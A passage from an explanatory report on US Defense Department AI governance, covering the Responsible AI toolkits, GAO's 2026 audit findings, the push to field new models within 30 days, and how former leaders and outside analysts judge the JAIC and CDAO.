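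The toolkit lets each team decide what counts as passing. A careful team will find problems this way, but a hurried one can write easy answers and move on. *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024) describes the "gates" between stages as recommended considerations. Johnson and Hanna hoped to use the existing reviews of autonomous weapons, which already call for consistency with the AI Ethical Principles, as a trial for putting the same requirement into other policies. Until those policies include it, much depends on whether someone with time and authority reads the team's answers.

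The CDAO launched a second version of the toolkit, for generative AI, in December 2024 (CDAO, *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo*, 2024). It has its own assessments and tools for putting an earlier memo on generative AI into practice. Generative models fit the original procedure less well because the "reliable" principle calls for testing within explicit, well-defined uses. A vehicle detector has one such use, while a chatbot may both summarize reports and suggest targets.

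### GAO's 2026 audit

From September 2024 to October 2026, GAO audited the department's work on Responsible AI, and it published its report on October 14, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) relay the report's detailed findings.

In April 2026, almost four years after Hicks signed the Pathway, the CDAO's records listed 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort as unfinished. The office had few people to finish them. A 2023 memo authorized 10 Responsible AI positions, including an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others while the office restructured after its 2025 move under Research and Engineering.

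The Responsible AI Working Council, where components are supposed to share problems and solutions, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including developing the generative AI toolkit. Officials from four components told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they had during the gap. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its Pathway work, and the Air Force had difficulty learning about other components' practices while it set up its own oversight. The lapse began more than a year before Hegseth's strategy, so the strategy did not cause it. The council has met again since, but GAO found that it still had no charter and said it "is at risk of lapsing again".

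GAO also surveyed 10 components between June 12 and August 14, 2025: the five military services, two combatant commands (Cyber Command and Special Operations Command) and three agencies (the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency). Each component answered about a single use of AI.

| Subject | Answers from the 10 components |
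|---|---|
| Oversight bodies | 9 had set them up in guidance or started to |
| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
| Requirements for the system | 4 said none matched the Responsible AI tenets |
| Operational risks | 6 had identified some; 4 had not |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 expected it; 3 did not know |

GAO warns that 10 cases cannot represent the whole department. The survey also closed on the day Feinberg moved the CDAO, five months before the new strategy, so it does not measure the strategy's effects. Within those limits, the components had made more progress in creating committees than in applying the tenets to particular systems. The four projects that had identified no operational risks are the most worrying, because a team that has listed no risks has nothing to write statements of concern about, though some of these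 projects may have been at an early stage.

The Marine Corps said in a written answer that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, although Johnson and Hanna had listed classified versions among their plans in February 2024. The Air Force said in its written answer that companies' proprietary models came with too little information about their data, algorithms or characteristics. This makes the "traceable" principle harder to meet, and more testing by the buyer can only partly make up for the missing information.

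GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and deal with the staffing needs of its Responsible AI Division. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email, but both were still open in late October. GAO had earlier recommended a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce, and that recommendation was still open in September 2025. GAO now suggests that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's older recommendations on AI collaboration and staffing.

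### Speed and testing after January 2026

Hegseth's strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". It requires the CDAO to get the latest AI models to users within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. It also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, that can waive any non-statutory requirement. The department issued the AI Ethical Principles, the Pathway and the toolkits on its own authority, so the board could presumably waive their requirements.

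In the Department of War memo, Hegseth argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". On this view, the side that learns fastest wins. New models are also more capable and more robust than old ones, so a long review can leave troops with a worse tool. Under the strategy, operators would try a system, report problems within days and get an improved version.

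Thirty days is very short by the department's own standards. Ordering outside testing through the contract the JAIC started can take up to 90 days before any test begins. The CDAO could place orders in advance and rerun the same tests on each new model, but it would need to have the tests ready and people to run them.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that the Pentagon lacks both. Chaudhry works at the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organization, but both writers call the removal of old barriers long overdue. They would let new models onto networks under provisional security approvals, since the usual approval can take 12 to 18 months. They also want a separate check, which no one could relax, on whether a model does what its vendor says. They think this check would also speed adoption, because operators avoid tools they do not trust.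 The Pathway made the same argument in 2022.

They see two offices that could do the checking. The CDAO's Responsible AI staff began to build clearer testing processes in spring 2026 but then lost people to a buyout program and a return-to-office order. The other is the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of weapons and other systems under realistic conditions. Hegseth cut its staff roughly in half in May 2025 and allowed seven days for the change. Kane and Chaudhry report that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list and has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. Meanwhile, the number of companies cleared to supply frontier AI to the most highly classified networks rose from one to eight on May 1, 2026.

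Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on June 5, 2026. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it made assurance one of its four pillars and ordered standard testing methods and a reserve corps of outside experts. But it named no office to lead assurance and provided no money for it, while repeating the demand to deploy new models within a month.

Kane and Chaudhry's most concrete evidence comes from 2024 evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. The figures are old, and they do not measure how analysts perform with Maven's help, which is closer to how the military uses it. Doctrine also requires positive identification, an estimate of harm to civilians and a legal review before the military can strike an object Maven has identified. Those checks take time, however, and in the 2026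 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Maven with Anthropic's Claude to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry say that no one can tell how many of Maven's identifications in that campaign were correct.

Much of the disagreement is about whether use in the field can replace testing beforehand. It often can for a chatbot that drafts routine memos, because the person who asked for the memo will notice many of the errors and can fix them. In targeting, a mistake may be irreversible, and the operator may never learn of it. The strategy sets the same 30-day goal for both. The Defense Innovation Board's 2019 proposal to sort uses by risk would have allowed fast deployment for the chatbot and a longer check for targeting.

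Congress has tried to add capacity for testing and oversight. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 provided for a sandbox for testing AI, a cross-functional team to evaluate it and a governance subcommittee to assign responsibility for oversight. In August 2026, Kane and Chaudhry reported that the department had established none of the three, though all the deadlines had passed. It is unclear whether the department has established any since.

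## How former leaders and outside analysts judge the center

Most of the people who have publicly assessed the JAIC worked for it or close to it. Jack Shanahan and Michael Groen were its two permanent directors, and Gregory Allen was its director of strategy and policy. Radha Plumb later headed the CDAO, and Michael Horowitz was a deputy assistant secretary of defense responsible for emerging capabilities. They know the subject well, but they have reasons to want a powerful central AI office. GAO and the Congressional Research Service, which work for Congress, had no such stake. The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, falls in between because Shanahan requested its study while running the center.

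### Credit for an early start

In 2022, as the CDAO was absorbing the JAIC, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why DoD’s New Approach to Data and Artificial Intelligence Should Enhance National Defense* credited the center with "getting AI on the agenda". It also credited the center with teaching staff about AI and data, through efforts such as "AI 101", and with making some progress on connecting the department's scattered data. It argued that a separate center had become less necessary because the military services were by then investing more in AI.

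It is hard to tell how much of that investment the JAIC caused, because commercial AI was improving quickly in the same years and Congress was pressing the department to act. The commentators also cite a count by the company Govini, which found that 15 defense organizations worked on AI or related technology in fiscal year 2021, often without formal coordination. Coordinating this work was one of the JAIC's founding goals, so the center did better at raising interest in AI than at organizing the department's work on it.

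Shanahan said in ITIF's 2021 podcast *AI and Defense Innovation, With Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan* that the JAIC had taken on an education and training strategy for the whole department, with help from Congress, but that the department still had "a long way to go".

### Too little authority

For *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, 2020), RAND researchers interviewed 102 people in 2019, 59 of them in the Pentagon. The report concludes that the department had failed to give the JAIC the visibility, authority and resource commitments it needed. The center could not direct spending on the large AI projects it was supposed to coordinate, or stop those that did not fit the department's strategy. It could list them, but even that was difficult because it was unclear who decided what counted as an AI project.

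RAND also found that interviewees disagreed about what the JAIC was for, a problem that more authority would not have solved. Some wanted a library of good practice, others a center for a few technical jobs, and others an agency reporting to the secretary or deputy secretary. RAND thought the Defense Department had not decided either. RAND found the mission of spreading AI across the department too vague to plan around and recommended a five-year road map with measurable goals.

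When the study came out, Breaking Defense cautioned readers that the JAIC's director had hired RAND. The recommendation to strengthen the JAIC deserves some suspicion because the JAIC ordered the study. But RAND also criticized the center's lack of a plan, and the study's finding about money matches what Shanahan and Deasy had told Congress about the limits of the JAIC's role.

RAND proposed two remedies. The first would have given the JAIC power over AI budgets and personnel in the services, which would have required Congress to reverse its recent decentralization of buying decisions. The second was a council of the services' AI chiefs, chaired by the JAIC's director, who would not have had the power to overrule them. In January 2021 Congress made the director report to a more senior official and gave the director power to buy some AI directly, which was much less authority than the first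 remedy would have provided. A year later, the Council on Foreign Relations commentators still thought the JAIC could not advance adoption in the services on its own, although a year is a short time to judge the changes.

In a March 2022 report on the Pentagon's AI planning and coordination, GAO found that none of the department's nine AI strategies and plans fully described the necessary resources or the risks, that the department's inventory of AI projects left out classified work, and that the department had not settled which organization was responsible for what. The Pentagon agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations.

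| What GAO recommended in 2022 | Status |
|---|---|
| Make future AI strategies comprehensive | Closed after the 2023 strategy |
| Review the strategy regularly | Closed; 2024 guidance set up an annual review |
| Write a road map for the AI inventory and budget data | Closed |
| Define outcomes and ways to measure them | Closed |
| Write a road map for the Joint Common Foundation and its users | Closed, although the department later dropped the platform |
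| Agree on common AI terms | Closed; the CDAO issued a lexicon in September 2023 |
| Define the roles of the services and other organizations | Open; officials expect to finish by April 2027 |

The open recommendation is the one most directly related to authority. The CDAO issued its charter in November 2024 and planned a second directive on the components' roles, but it had not published that directive when the office moved in August 2025. The move also required changes to the charter. If officials meet their April 2027 estimate, the department will have settled these roles almost nine years after the JAIC opened. The JAIC therefore had a real handicap, but the CDAO has had much the same one despite its larger remit.

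### Too many tasks

The Council on Foreign Relations commentators also thought the JAIC had too many missions. It advised the department on adopting AI, funded research and built tools. They said it therefore arguably lacked the focus to lead on policy and the technical ability to lead on algorithms.

The center had already acted on part of this criticism with "JAIC 2.0". It wanted AI that components could reuse instead of one-off products, according to GovCIO Media's *Acting JAIC Director*. That was a sensible response to a small staff, which RAND puts at 75 positions in fiscal year 2020. But the center still had several jobs, because it continued its work on ethics, education and the forum with allies alongside the new services.

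The technical half of the criticism matters less than it seems. Shanahan told ITIF that the Pentagon could not compete with Google, Microsoft or Amazon for people with doctorates in machine learning, so both Maven and the JAIC looked to commercial technology first. An office with that approach needs enough expertise to choose outside algorithms, test them and get them working on military networks, but it does not have to lead the world in developing them.

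The commentators are partly right about policy, since the JAIC did not write the AI Ethical Principles. But Hicks chose the center's director to coordinate Responsible AI, which suggests that it had something to offer on policy.

### Pentagon processes

Allen puts most of the blame outside the center. In *Written Statement of Gregory C. Allen*, he told a Senate forum on AI that the Pentagon's policies and processes hindered adoption more than the state of the technology did.

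His main example is the program of record, which has its own budget line. AI projects outside such programs often struggle once development ends, because they have trouble sustaining the system themselves or finding an organization that can. But each program of record traditionally supplies its own computing equipment, so teams start almost from scratch and their systems have difficulty sharing data. Allen wanted Congress to pay for shared infrastructure and to create new programs of record for a few important uses, such as cheap drones that a commander can risk losing.

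He also complained that rules on staffing, and on what each category of money can pay for, make it hard for combatant commands to spend time on feedback or give developers operational data, and that the few AI experts in government spend much of their time on bureaucracy. In CSIS's *AI Transformation at the DOD* (2024), Allen recalled how hard it had been to give a private company's algorithm any access to Pentagon networks or data. Plumb, then head of the CDAO, pointed to SUNet, an environment where companies can test their software on the department's nonclassified data. Allen noted that Maven and the JAIC had invested in it before the CDAO did.

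Groen gives a related explanation but stresses culture over rules. In The Cipher Brief's *Expert Q&A*, an interview from early 2025, he said he was not concerned about the technical side. He joked that the Pentagon's five corners give each service one to back into, where it can protect its data and money from the others. His practical test was whether the Air Force would let the Marine Corps use its data for an algorithm. He recommended repeated practice on real problems, as in the Global Information Dominance Experiments, where staff went to a combatant command, chose a problem and wrote software for it.

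Both accounts are convenient for former JAIC leaders because they place the fault with the rest of the department. They also overlap with RAND's account. A center that controlled budgets could have paid to keep a good tool running, and one that could give orders might have made the services share their data. Allen's point about programs of record differs most from the others, because a project can have strong support from senior leaders and still lack a secure source of money for the following year.

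### What became of the Joint Common Foundation

The Joint Common Foundation, the JAIC's shared platform for data and AI development, is a good test of these explanations because it was central to the JAIC's plans. Work on it had begun by 2019. In September 2020 it was still an early prototype, but some users inside the department already had access, according to Janes' *Pentagon fields early version of advanced AI development platform*. HSToday described it as the heart of "JAIC 2.0".

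The JAIC could build its platform, the Joint Common Foundation, without power over the services, but it needed the services to use it. In March 2022 GAO found that the center had no plan covering all the requirements and milestones for developing the platform and bringing users onto it. By January 2023 the CDAO had merged the platform's main parts into the data platform Advana. In September 2025 the CDAO confirmed to GAO that the department had stopped supporting the Joint Common Foundation and that users had adopted other tools for the same needs. GAO reasonably counted its recommendation as implemented, based on a road map and those replacements, but that does not mean the JAIC's platform survived.

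Advana had advantages that the JAIC's platform lacked. It began with one clear job, tracking what the Pentagon bought and where those purchases went, and department leaders pushed commanders "hard" to adopt it, according to Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025). It had about 20,000 users within months and more than 72,000 by 2023. The comparison favors RAND's explanation, including its point about a precise purpose. It gives less support to the idea that the JAIC simply had too many tasks, though a busier staff may have had less time to recruit users.

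Advana's later history fits Allen's explanation better. The CDAO paused new development in June 2024 because the platform could not handle its own growth. Defense One reports that the office lost two top architects and nearly 60% of its workers in the personnel cuts of 2025. The contract meant to pay for the rebuilding went on hold in July. As late as February 2025, a senior official still only hoped to make Advana a program of record. The department called claims of dysfunction "unfounded", and a person familiar with the contracts attributed the reductions in contract staff to normal transitions. Still, although the platform had taken in the JAIC's work and had tens of thousands of users, its future was uncertain.

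Two smaller JAIC projects did reach new owners. The JAIC announced that it transferred GAMECHANGER, a search engine for the department's policy documents, to the comptroller on February 1, 2022, when the tool had more than 7,500 users and 38,000 documents. GAMECHANGER already ran on Advana, and the comptroller's office wanted to use it to search budget documents.

The other was a model of helicopter engine health. *The Power of Data Analytics in Aviation Sustainment*, by Slusser of the Army's 160th Special Operations Aviation Regiment, recounts that the regiment had been collecting maintenance data since 2011 and came to the JAIC's first meeting on predictive maintenance knowing which engine caused it the most trouble. Carnegie Mellon researchers then built a model to spot signs that an engine might fail within a few flight hours, such as overheating during startup (Carnegie Mellon University,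 2021). According to the JAIC's *Mission Ready*, the model was handed over to the regiment, whose own developers installed it on the regiment's network and on a laptop kit for use in the field. Slusser gives no figures for failures prevented or money saved.

In both cases the new owner had a specific use for the tool and a place to run it, which was much harder to arrange for a platform intended for everyone. Repeating the helicopter work elsewhere was also harder. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) found that the services had made limited progress on predictive maintenance until recently, 20 years after the department first told them to start.

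### Shanahan on mistakes and data

Shanahan calls Maven and the JAIC "two AI startups" and told ITIF that, like any startup, they "made a lot of mistakes". He named few of them, the clearest being that he underestimated how hard it would be to get usable data.

The Maven team had expected an easy start because the military had tens of thousands of hours of drone video. But much of it was on tapes, some units discarded their recordings after a time, and people had to drive around in pickup trucks to collect what was left. Ten hours of a 12-hour flight might show only clouds or empty ground, and at first staff had to review it all by hand. Civilian image collections couldn't replace this footage. Shanahan explained in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s AI Problem Is ‘Dirty’ Data* (2019) that a model trained on very clean pictures fails in smoke, haze and fog, and that Maven may not have had enough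 pictures of camels. A model trained on ordinary video didn't work on infrared either. By his account, Maven's accuracy was about 50-50 at first, and users became cynical if six months passed without an update.

Shanahan said that when he set up the JAIC, he tried to fix what he had done badly at Maven. He had recognized the data problem, but it persisted. In late 2019 he could not think of any military data that was "really truly AI-ready". The following May, the JAIC asked companies for help with its helicopter project because aircraft records had problems with accuracy and completeness, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Wants Better Data For Its Predictive Aircraft Maintenance AI* (2020). Slusser says one cause was that mechanics often filed faults under codes that were too general or wrong. The regiment wrote software that read the mechanics' notes and corrected the codes.

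Shanahan did not think another data standard would help, because the department already had more than a thousand and did not enforce them consistently. He wanted managers of weapons programs to look after data as carefully as hardware. This again depended on people the JAIC did not command.

Shanahan's more recent interviews seem to have moved on from data. The summary of CNAS's *AI, Trust, and the Future of Warfare* (2026) describes a conversation about building new organizations and earning trust, while the summary of DefenseScoop's *Jack Shanahan* lists talks with China and the balance between speed and safety. Neither summary mentions data. The data problem remains, however. In May 2026 Andrew Mapes, then the CDAO's acting principal deputy, told Federal News Network that none of the office's AI would succeed unless the department got its "data house in order".

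### Whether the 2025 move demoted AI

The argument about authority resumed in August 2025, when Feinberg moved the CDAO under Research and Engineering. Shanahan said that, whatever the intent, the message to the force was "loud and clear: This isn't a priority", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it’s ‘demoting AI’*. He thought the move would have made more sense if the department had been much further along in using AI. He also worried about the office's ties with the combatant commands, which had tested and used its technology but did not appear in Feinberg's memo.

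Horowitz called demoting AI at that point "pretty risky," but said the move could work if AI had already gained enough momentum inside the services that they no longer needed a powerful central office. RAND had also expected a central office to become unnecessary, but only after ten years or more.

In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) argue that AI projects would now have to go through the ordinary, slow administrative and budget process, and that the military would treat AI as a research subject instead of something ready to use. Their best evidence is a system for connecting commanders and data across the services. Under the CDAO's leadership, the system went from being widely criticized to having a basic working version in 18 months, and it was in use worldwide six months later. That is an achievement, but Plumb had led the office responsible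 for it, and one success does not show that the reporting line was the reason.

A defense official answered that the move would add no layers of review and would create "a powerful innovation engine" from laboratory to battlefield. Some officials who spoke to Defense One hoped that a new boss would restore the staff Advana had lost. Another official feared that tools close to deployment would turn into a "science project".

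Mapes gave the fullest defense of the move nine months later. He said it had made AI "more prominent" and let the office work faster, partly because the office no longer had to maintain its own business office. As one of the office's leaders, he could hardly have criticized the move in public, but the rapid spread of GenAI.mil supports his claim about speed. Departures from the office weaken his case. Its chief, Douglas Matty, left in December 2025 to work on the Golden Dome missile defense project, and DefenseScoop (2025) reported an exodus of senior leaders and technical staff. Heavy losses had begun before August, however, so the move cannot explain all of them. The move was also supposed to avoid bureaucracy, but updating the CDAO's charter has been slow. Feinberg's memo allowed three months for proposals, and a year later officials were still coordinating the changes.

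The Congressional Research Service called the CDAO's move under Research and Engineering "an effective demotion" and compared the office with the Defense Innovation Unit, which once reported there too. Senior officials reportedly said the arrangement had "impeded its influence". In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024, Congress ordered the unit's director to report directly to the secretary. The Service suggested that Congress might consider the same for the CDAO.

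It is only one precedent, and the two offices do different work, but it is the closest the department has come to testing both arrangements. Hegseth's later overhaul did the opposite and put the Defense Innovation Unit under Michael as well, according to the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*.
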